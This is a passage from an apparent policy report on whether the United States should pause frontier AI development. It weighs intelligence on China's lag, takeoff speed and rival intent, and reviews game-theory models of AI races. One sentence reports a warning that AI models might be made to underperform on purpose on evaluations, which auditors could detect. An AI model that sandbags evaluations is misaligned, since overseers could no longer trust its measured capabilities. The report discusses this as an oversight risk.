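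If overtaking and takeoff length are independent, the comparison is simple. Let *s* be the probability of a takeoff under 12 months and *m* the probability of one between 12 and 18. The pause is better when

*q* < *m*/(1 − *s*).

With the even spread, this is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. As with the earlier break-even probability, advisers who accept that figure can focus their debate on whether the follower has more than a 25% chance of overtaking during the pause.

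Advisers with other views of takeoff will have a different threshold. The last column of this table assumes a 25% chance of being overtaken.

| Chance of a takeoff under 12 months | Chance of one between 12 and 18 months | Pause is better if the chance of being overtaken is below | Improvement from learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 15 points |
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 7.5 points |
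| 20% | 50% | 63% | 7.5 points |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 5 points |

When a pause and carrying on can each only succeed or fail, full information is worth at most the probability that only the pause fails or the probability that only carrying on fails, whichever is smaller. These probabilities are equal in the top row, so the two policies tie and information is worth a lot. In the other rows, one policy is clearly better from the start, so new information is less likely to change the choice.

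The advisers in the second and third rows would choose different policies, but they could still agree on what to investigate. Both would gain the full 7.5 points by learning either takeoff length alone or catch-up time and effort together. Either option can replace the other whatever the probabilities, as long as all failures count equally.

The 4.5-month threshold is less dependable because it assumes that every level of effort is equally likely. If the follower were certain to race at full speed, the threshold would be six months, and at half speed it would be three. Asking whether catch-up time exceeds six months avoids this assumption. If it does, no follower can overtake, and the pause is at least as good as carrying on in every run. If every level of effort is equally likely, the answer would cut the failure rate to 30%, close to the 28.75% from the 4.5-month question. An agency that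 knows little about the rival's intent should probably ask the six-month question.

### Measuring the value of facts in larger models

No one can work out these values by hand for a model with twelve inputs, such as the version of Gan's model described earlier. But analysts can estimate them from runs they already have. If *u*ᵢ is the value of policy *i*, the value of learning an input *x* is

E[maxᵢ E(*u*ᵢ | *x*)] − maxᵢ E(*u*ᵢ).

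The first term is the average result when the government learns *x* and then picks the best policy. The second is the result of the best policy chosen without learning *x*. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of partial perfect information. The information is "perfect" because it gives *x* exactly, and "partial" because other inputs remain unknown. Heath and colleagues point out that perfect information is rarely available, so its value is an upper limit on what further research is worth. The same limit applies to an intelligence report.

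They also describe a simple way to estimate this value for a single input:

1. Run every policy on the same sample of inputs.
2. Sort the runs by the input of interest and divide them into groups.
3. Within each group, average the results of each policy and keep the best average.
4. Average those best results over all the groups, and subtract the result of the best single policy for the whole sample.

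The estimate depends on the number of groups. In the pause example, sorting the 1,800 runs by catch-up time into three groups of 600 gives an estimated failure rate of about 28.9%, very close to the true 28.75%. With only one group, every fact would appear worthless. With 1,800 groups of one run each, the estimate would be 25%, the same as for learning everything. Each group would contain a single known outcome, so information from the other inputs would be wrongly attributed to catch-up time.

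When analysts might learn several inputs at once, Heath and colleagues recommend regression. Analysts fit a curve that predicts each policy's result from those inputs, take the best policy's predicted result in each run, and average these predictions across runs. The curve has to allow the inputs to interact because, for example, the danger from a follower three months behind depends on its effort. A regression that only added a catch-up effect to an effort effect would represent that badly. *Value of Information* (2017) mentions a type of smooth curve that handles such interactions.

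These estimates depend on how the analysts sampled the inputs. The analysts can reweight the runs to represent several views of what is likely, as they would to test a box, and recalculate the value of learning each fact. If catch-up time ranks near the top under most views, the agency has a good reason to gather intelligence on it even without an agreed forecast.

Regret can be used to rank questions without probabilities. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes this approach in software that asks people about their preferences. The software recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret, given the answers so far, and selects its next question to reduce that regret.

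In the pause example, each policy could fail where the other would have succeeded, so the worst-case regret starts at one failure for both. Learning takeoff length always reduces this regret to zero, as does learning both catch-up time and effort. Learning catch-up time alone eliminates it only if that time turns out to be longer than six months. Under a strict worst-case rule, learning catch-up time alone would therefore have no value, although on average it provides three quarters of the possible gain.

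This rule seems too severe for choosing intelligence targets. The paper, which proposes a different method, also criticises regret-based methods for assuming perfect answers, since people's answers can be imprecise or contradictory, as can intelligence reports. Regret also depends on the list of options. Adding a policy that nobody will choose can change which of the others has the smallest regret, so an official could add one to get the result they want. Averages under several sets of probabilities are a better main measure, with regret as a check for facts that would settle the matter completely.

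### Signposts and warning time

A government can also begin a pause without knowing enough and watch for signs that it should end the pause. This requires an adaptive plan, which lists actions to take now, signposts to monitor, and what to do if a signpost is reached. The signposts can come from the vulnerability map. Lempert (2018) describes how this worked for the Colorado River, where the existing management plan was vulnerable to the average flow over fifty years and the driest eight-year period. Nobody can observe a fifty-year average in time to act on it, so the resulting strategies included trends to monitor. Catch-up time is similarly hard to observe, because it is how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped.

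The idea of a signpost comes from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for those that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan would fail without them, and vulnerable to events. Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a 1987 case that resembles the problem of lead persistence. A proposed doctrine rested on the unexamined assumption that the United States would keep its lead in advanced long-range weapons. Once planners noticed this, they changed the doctrine to stress the need to maintain that lead.

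In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly shows a change in an assumption's vulnerability. They found signposts easier to identify for technology than for politics. An opponent's new weapon appears in a demonstration before it enters service, and planners know roughly how long the gap will be. But Dewar and colleagues could not name a single event that would prove the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and even several peacekeeping missions in a row would leave room for doubt. For a pause, signs of the follower's technical progress may therefore be better signposts than signs of its intent.

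An exercise from the same project could help produce questions about AI. Experts imagined that they had heard no news for thirty years and had to judge whether the Army's concept of operations still suited the world. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions. They saw one another's questions, revised their own, then ranked them and explained how each related to a change in the concept. Sixteen people began the exercise and fourteen finished.

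Officials considering a pause could do the same, and analysts could then use the model to see which answers would change the officials' choice. Some questions would probably be interesting but useless, like asking about a competing bid for a job that is too expensive to take.

A signpost is useful only if there is time to act on it. Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be warning that an assumption is failing, and if so, whether it will come early enough. If it will come early enough, planners can wait. If there will be no warning, they can still wait if the response is quick enough to work after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. For example, a leader that can restart training in a month may be able to wait for signs that the follower is closing in. But if the leader needs inspection equipment that takes two years to develop, it can't wait for a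 sign that comes three months before the assumption fails.

Analysts can put such decisions in sequence with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013. They find each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its goals, and draw the policies that could follow it as branching routes. The method developed in water management, where a river authority might raise its dikes now and keep land free for a wider channel later. For AI, one route might start with a pause and branch to a restart if the follower gets close, or to a longer pause if the follower also stops. The authority choosing the route has to keep later branches open. For example, a leader that dispersed its engineers during a pause might be unable to restart in time.

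The pause example shows how much such a plan could gain. Suppose the leader can see its remaining lead and needs *w* months of warning to allow for old intelligence and restart time. It could end the pause when its lead falls to *w* months. If it also knows the follower's speed, it could instead wait until the follower is *w* months from catching up at that speed. A false alarm is a pause that ends early, or never begins, even though the leader would have stayed ahead for the full six months.

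| Warning needed | False alarms, using lead only | Plan fails, using lead only | False alarms, using lead and speed | Plan fails, using lead and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 22.5% |
| 1 month | 8% | 24% | 4% | 23% |
| 3 months | 25% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 6 months | 50% | 32.5% | 25% | 27.5% |

With the lead-only rule, false alarms occur in *w*/12 of all runs and the average pause lasts 5.25 − *w*/2 months. With the other rule, the figures are *w*/24 and 5.25 − *w*/4 months. Each month of pause protects against another thirtieth of the possible takeoff lengths, so the failure rate is 40% minus the average pause length in months divided by 30. The follower never overtakes in these runs, and all the failures come from too little safety work.

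Even if they need six months' warning, both rules fail less often than the fixed pause, which fails 40% of the time. If it needs no warning, the adaptive plan also fails less than 25% of the time, the rate a government could achieve by learning everything and then choosing between the two fixed policies. A pause that ends after four months still provides four months of safety work, but neither fixed policy allows such a pause.

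Knowing the follower's speed halves the false alarms, but a follower could exploit a rule that relies on it by speeding up. A leader that needs three months' warning and uses the speed rule would let a half-speed follower come within 1.5 months before restarting. If the follower then doubled its speed, it would catch up in 1.5 months, before the leader was ready. Under the lead-only rule, the leader would have restarted when the follower was three months behind and been ready in time. A leader that doubts the follower's intentions should probably accept the extra false alarms.

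These results also assume that the leader measures its lead accurately. Dewar and colleagues warn that an opponent may fake signposts, so they prefer ones that are hard to misrepresent. They suggest using several for each assumption, and note that an intelligence agency may be better placed than the planners to monitor them.

A leader watching more than one signpost has to decide how many must indicate danger before it acts. Suppose two signposts each detect 80% of dangerous followers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors. Acting on either signpost catches 96% of the dangerous followers but flags 19% of the harmless ones. Waiting for both reduces false alarms to 1% but misses 36% of the dangerous followers. If the follower can falsify both signposts with the same deception, their errors are not independent, and watching two may be little better than watching one.

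## What is known about a rival's lag, speed and intent?

A leader that plans to end its pause when the follower comes within three months has to know how far behind the follower is. In late 2026, published figures put the best Chinese models anywhere from a few weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. Takeoff length is less certain, because nobody has been through a takeoff. The rival's intent is the least certain, and the Chinese government itself may not know what it would do if the United States stopped.

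### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Analysts usually measure a lag by giving the same tests to many models. They then ask how long ago an American developer first released one as good as the best Chinese model today. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro using a statistical model borrowed from school examinations. Each AI model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

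Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Fitting this to all the results gives one score per model. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, close to the score of a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means its odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times those of DeepSeek V4.

The lag was only about two months on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. The choice of tests matters because the gap varies widely between them. DeepSeek V4 came within a few points of GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking problems. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private results are more trustworthy because developers can tune a model to a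 public test, and the answers can leak into its training data.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had cast doubt on estimates that America led by six to twelve months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in government tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. These tests covered only hacking, and a country could trail there but be level in other fields.

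Several other estimates use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest are mostly Chinese, so they are a fair stand-in for the rival's models. Import AI (2026) reports the British institute's estimate for hacking skills, Epoch AI tracks an index of general capability, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score.

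| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | May 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's choice of tests | May 2026 | 2 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking skills | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models, hacking skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Chinese models on Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
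| Kimi K3.1 Pro, counted by Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

China's lag behind the United States has probably shrunk during 2026, though by less than reported in headlines. Fortune (2026) quoted a Stanford University summary saying that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", but that comparison also covers scientific citations and industrial robots.

A lag measured on a single day can mislead, because it depends on who released a model last. Suppose each Chinese flagship matches the American frontier of three months earlier, and three months pass between flagships. The measured lag would then climb from three months to six and drop back, although nobody had become better or worse at building AI. Something like this happened in the autumn, when two quiet months after K3 led many people to conclude that the gap had reopened, as She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) describes in the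 Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. A government using the lag as a signpost should watch an average over several releases, because otherwise a single release may lead it to restart training.

### Hidden models and undeclared compute

All of these figures compare released models, whereas a pause would freeze the leader at its best internal one. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum discussion, shows how much this can change the estimated lag. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the gap looked like two months or less. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February, and counting it raises the estimate to about six months, assuming Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

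The US government can ask its own companies about models they have not released, but it can't ask a Chinese laboratory such as Moonshot. If a Chinese laboratory routinely held models back for three months, the true lag would be about three months shorter than the lag measured from public releases, and no test of released models would reveal the difference. Knowing how long Chinese laboratories wait before release would therefore be more useful than another benchmark.

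Compute is easier to observe, at least in part. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI and the main American advantage. Large data centres show up in satellite images and need a lot of power. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI sites had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, though, and outsiders may miss smuggled chips or chips that a Chinese company rents abroad.

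In the earlier example, a follower 60 steps behind gets four fifths of its progress from the leader and takes twelve months to catch up. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, secretly doubling the follower's compute would cut that to about ten months, and quadrupling it to about eight. Stealing a model that closed half the gap would also cut the time to about eight months, and stealing the leader's best model would cut it to almost nothing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies are far from secure against a state. It also argues that a leader who slowed down while improving security could end up with a longer lead than one who raced and had its models stolen.

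### From lag to catch-up time

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Its reason is that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would dry up if the leader stopped. The figures are a forecasting group's judgment, not a measurement, but the logic matches the follower models described earlier. With constant speeds, the catch-up time depends on the lag and the share of progress that comes from the leader:

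| Lag | No progress from the leader | Half | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.4 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months |

A modeller could sample lags from 1 to 14 months, the longest Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, and shares from zero to four fifths. Catch-up times would then range from about 1 to 28 months. A year is a reasonable central value if the AI Futures Project is right about the lag. If Raschka's estimate of three months is closer, the catch-up time is three to six months, and a follower at full speed could catch up during a six-month pause.

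Whether a pause is safe depends partly on how much Chinese AI progress relies on distilling American models, which has long been disputed. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If distillation drives Chinese progress, a pause would deprive the follower of new models to distil, and the leader could stop for longer. She Zongming rejects that explanation. Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own architecture, and K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had tightened their defences. If She Zongming is right, the follower can keep advancing alone, and a pause is riskier.

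One release doesn't settle the question. Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences were in place, and a company accused of copying has a strong incentive to stress its originality. American companies hold some of the best evidence in their records of who queried their models and how often. But an agency couldn't tell from those records how much the copied data helped. It would need to learn how the Chinese laboratories train their models, preferably from someone who works in one.

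### How long would a takeoff last?

Gan's model rests on a figure of 18 months for takeoff, a convenient middle value with very little evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project offered the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

Expert surveys don't offer much more. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes a survey whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous round. The survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. RAND concludes that the methods are immature, with few resolved forecasts to check anyone's record against. These surveys mostly ask when a milestone will arrive, but the pause model needs the time between two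 milestones. One question in the survey comes closer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

Sceptics of a fast takeoff can accept that AI will automate a great deal of research and still doubt that progress will speed up much. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes roughly this position. A simple calculation shows why it is coherent. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does that share *k* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

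1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the work between the two milestones would take ten years at the human pace. Finishing it in 18 months would require a 6.7-fold speed-up, so AI would have to take over at least 85% of the work, even if it did its share instantly. If AI did only half the work, also instantly, the takeoff would last five years. Automating coding alone may not reach 85%, because researchers also wait for experiments to run and decide which ones to run.

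The evidence from 2026 fits a fast takeoff in engineering better than one in new ideas. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

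Models did worse at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI tested whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

RAND suggests two triggers for revising long timelines: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If several weeks means three working weeks, or 120 hours, models on METR's trend would reach the first trigger about eight months after November 2026, in the summer of 2027. OpenAI's 46% measures success on tasks that people chose to hand over. It leaves out the work they kept, so although it is close to half, it does not measure how much of AI research is automated. Both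 triggers would help to date the start of a takeoff, but neither gives its length.

Modellers should probably sample takeoff lengths from 6 to 60 months, rather than the 6 to 36 in the pause example. The wider range accounts for the view that experiments and judgment will slow progress, while still including takeoffs much shorter than 18 months.

A government would get most of what it could learn about takeoff length from laboratories in its own country. If American laboratories are ahead, they will automate their research first, and their records will show how much faster it goes. RAND thinks these laboratories are best placed to track this and calls inference from outside "far less reliable". But a company may not want to share such numbers with competitors or regulators. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for automated research and moving resources elsewhere once a company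 crosses one, which would give companies a reason to look slower than they are. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their AI underperform on purpose, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by retraining a model on the kind of task being tested.

Spying on the follower would still help if a Chinese laboratory found a faster route that the leader had missed, because the leader's experience would then be a poor guide to the follower's takeoff.

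### Is Beijing racing?

Chinese policy documents show that the government wants to lead in AI, but not whether it is racing to build superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of building a "world-leading" AI industry by 2030, according to Futurism. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, with targets of more than 70% use of intelligent devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country racing to build superintelligence might publish the same targets, since industry and customers would help pay for the chips.

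Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors have created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of those actors sell AI and benefit from the fear of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public", which leaves open the possibility of a secret programme. They also cite a press report that people in China have begun to talk about superintelligence.

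A Chinese analyst trying to judge US intent would have the same trouble. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The US government later allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange decision for a country in a race. An analyst who knew only one of these facts would misjudge US intent.

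The 2026 talks between the United States and China haven't cleared this up. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included it.

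Such statements should change an adviser's mind only to the extent that a restrained government is more likely to make them than a racing one. Suppose an adviser thinks a rival government is equally likely to be restrained or racing, and that a restrained government would endorse human control 90% of the time and a racing one 80%. An endorsement should then raise the adviser's estimate that the government is restrained from 50% to 53%. Admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres would instead raise the estimate from 50% to 91%, if a restrained government would do so half the time and a racing one only 5%. These numbers are invented, but inspections are stronger evidence because a racing government would give up a great deal by allowing them, while it can praise human control without giving up anything.

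Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which somebody knows, from mysteries, which nobody knows yet. The size of a data centre is a secret, but what Beijing would do if the United States paused is at least partly a mystery, so even a perfectly placed spy might not find out. China's leaders may not have decided, and their decision would depend on how the pause came about and who seemed to gain from it. If they have decided, they can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a data centre, which takes a year or more. Chinese companies may also race for commercial reasons whatever the government intends, so no single person decides how hard the follower races.

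For these reasons, a best estimate of rival intent would be falsely precise. Modellers should vary the follower's research effort and its adoption of the leader's methods, each from zero to full, and keep a separate map for each type of follower. Intelligence reports could narrow this range a little if they showed preparations that a restrained follower would have no reason to make, such as an order to pool the country's chips in one laboratory.

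### What governments have asked their agencies to find out

American officials have been asking for intelligence on foreign AI since at least October 2024, when President Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities in his national security memorandum on AI. The review aimed to better identify foreign threats to the American AI industry and its chip supply. This is mainly defensive work to find out who is trying to steal what.

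The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 bears more directly on the problem of a pause. It told the intelligence agencies to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, working with CAISI, the Department of Energy and White House staff. It also asked for regular comparisons of how far American and rival security services have adopted AI. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress then required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, whose work includes assessing adversaries' progress. The most visible products of this effort in 2026 are CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, models that anyone can obtain.

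The published requests in these documents cover projects, threats and adoption, but not how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped, or what the follower would do in the meantime. The detailed list of US intelligence priorities is classified and may include both questions. If it doesn't, an agency could meet every published request without filling the two largest gaps in the map.

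The table below lists signs an agency could watch. Each warning time is a rough judgment of how early the sign would appear before the follower's position changes. The last column covers hiding a sign as well as faking it.

| Observable | Source | Expected warning time | Ease of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of released Chinese models on private tests | CAISI and its British counterpart | None, since the model already exists | Easy to hide strength by holding models back, hard to fake it |
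| Delay between finishing a model and releasing it | Employees, intercepted messages | Weeks to months | Moderate |
| Construction of large data centres | Satellite images, power connections | A year or more | Hard to hide the site, easy to hide its use |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Customs records, suppliers, cloud companies | Several months | Moderate, through front companies |
| Mass querying of American models | Records of American AI companies | Weeks to months | Moderate, by spreading queries over many accounts |
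| Theft of a model | Network monitoring, counterintelligence | Days, or none | Easy |
| Speed-up of AI research in the leader's own laboratories | Company records, auditors | Months | Impossible for the rival, possible for the companies |
| Speed-up of AI research in the follower's laboratories | Employees, intercepted messages | Weeks to months | Easy |
| Policy documents and summit statements | Public record | Unreliable | Very easy |
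| An order to pool chips in one laboratory | Officials, movement of equipment and staff | Weeks to months | Moderate |
| Admission of foreign inspectors | The inspectors themselves | Lasts while they have access | Hard at declared sites, easy elsewhere |

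## Could better intelligence on a rival make the race more dangerous?

An agency that watched every sign in that table could still leave its government worse off, because the rival may react to being watched or learn something itself. Free information can't hurt a decision-maker acting alone, because they can ignore it, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out. The value-of-information calculation for the pause relied on the same reasoning, since it assumed that the follower's behaviour would stay the same while the leader learned about it.

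Howard's spy, whose report raised the construction company's average profit from 30 to 40, could instead lower it if the competitor found out. Suppose the competitor learns about the spy and realizes that the company will undercut any bid it sees, so it offers to do the work for 110 every time. The company now earns about 10, which is 20 less than it earned without a spy. Ignoring the report wouldn't help, because the company's old bid of just under 160 would always lose. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes the general mechanism, in which one player changes its move to allow for what it knows the other will learn.

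A rival can also learn from a country's silence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits Thomas Schelling with showing in 1960 that information can have negative value between strategic players. It considers a defender whose AI adviser can prove the defender's strength to an attacker. The adviser will do so whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker can take silence as a sign of weakness. Similarly, if a country let inspectors confirm its lead whenever the lead was long, its rivals could take a refusal as a sign that the lead had become short.

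More information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. An AI race is different because a catastrophe would hurt both sides.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn evenly between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are:

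- 1 for a team that wins without a disaster
- 1 − *e* for a team that loses to a safe winner
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

Here *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ sets how much capability matters, since giving up all safety adds only one point to a team's score.

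Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and neither knows any capabilities, not even its own. If both start at complete safety, each expects to win half the time. If one team then lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Since neither team gains by lowering its safety level, both stay completely safe.

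If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 therefore chooses a quarter of full safety, and one with 1.5 chooses three quarters. Weaker teams take more risk because they would otherwise probably lose. The stronger team still always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages two thirds and the average risk is one third.

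If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them, Δ, limits how safe the leader can be. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which earns it about *s* − Δ. Accepting defeat earns it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader must therefore keep *s* at or below Δ/*e* to deter the follower. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can have a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. A leader at least one point ahead can be completely safe. The average risk over all possible gaps is 42%.

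The same formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger does not always grow as teams learn more about each other, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper, although their abstract says it does. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, two teams are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own. Openness looks worse when capability matters more. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is known, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close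 in capability.

Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case in the table. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. But a laboratory that now tests its own models every week knows the results, so complete ignorance isn't a realistic option. Governments can still choose whether rivals should also know about each other. In the model, whether this makes the race more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much capability matters, and nobody has measured either.

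### When luck also decides the winner

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up for two states but let the weaker one win by luck. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)).

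The parameter *m* is decisiveness. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states are reluctant to do it.

After disclosure, states that discover a wide gap in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the race is safer if both states know both capabilities than if each knows only its own, as long as decisiveness is below about 6. Above that, disclosure makes the race more dangerous. As luck becomes more important, two evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities quickly return to safer choices, because a small cut in safety no longer settles the race. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

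The case for secrecy in very decisive races is weaker than this suggests. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of 49.5% with or without disclosure at the same enmity and μ. Any extra risk from disclosure when *m* is above 6 must therefore almost disappear again in the most decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues link a race's decisiveness to how well people understand how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it had begun to hide results and take more risks. By that reasoning, an AI race would become more decisive as developers grew confident in a known method, and disclosure that was harmless early on could become dangerous.

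Both papers find that enmity makes races more dangerous and that not knowing one's own capability never adds risk. Armstrong and colleagues find that whether disclosure helps depends on enmity and the importance of capability, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck as a factor and show that it can change whether disclosure helps or harms.

Neither paper covers the usual result of espionage, in which one side learns about the other without the other knowing. In both models, each side chooses its safety level only once, so nobody can pause, watch and restart. Both models measure the risk of disaster rather than the lead that remains, so their results apply most directly to a map that counts a catastrophe as failure.

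### Learning whether a rival has stopped

Learning that a rival is close may tempt both sides to cut corners, but learning that it has stopped can let both slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can change speed, if firms see each other's AI models six months late and safety advances at half of full speed, a cheating firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help, however. In their model of firms that stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all. The result depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive, measured in the model's units of time:

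| Average delay | What the firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Stop together at once, although racing until disaster is also an equilibrium |
| About 0.6 to 2.3 | Only race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 | Gain by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow |

At intermediate monitoring speeds, each firm learns of the other's actions quickly enough that it would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. A government that only partly improved its monitoring could therefore do more harm than one that left it unchanged.

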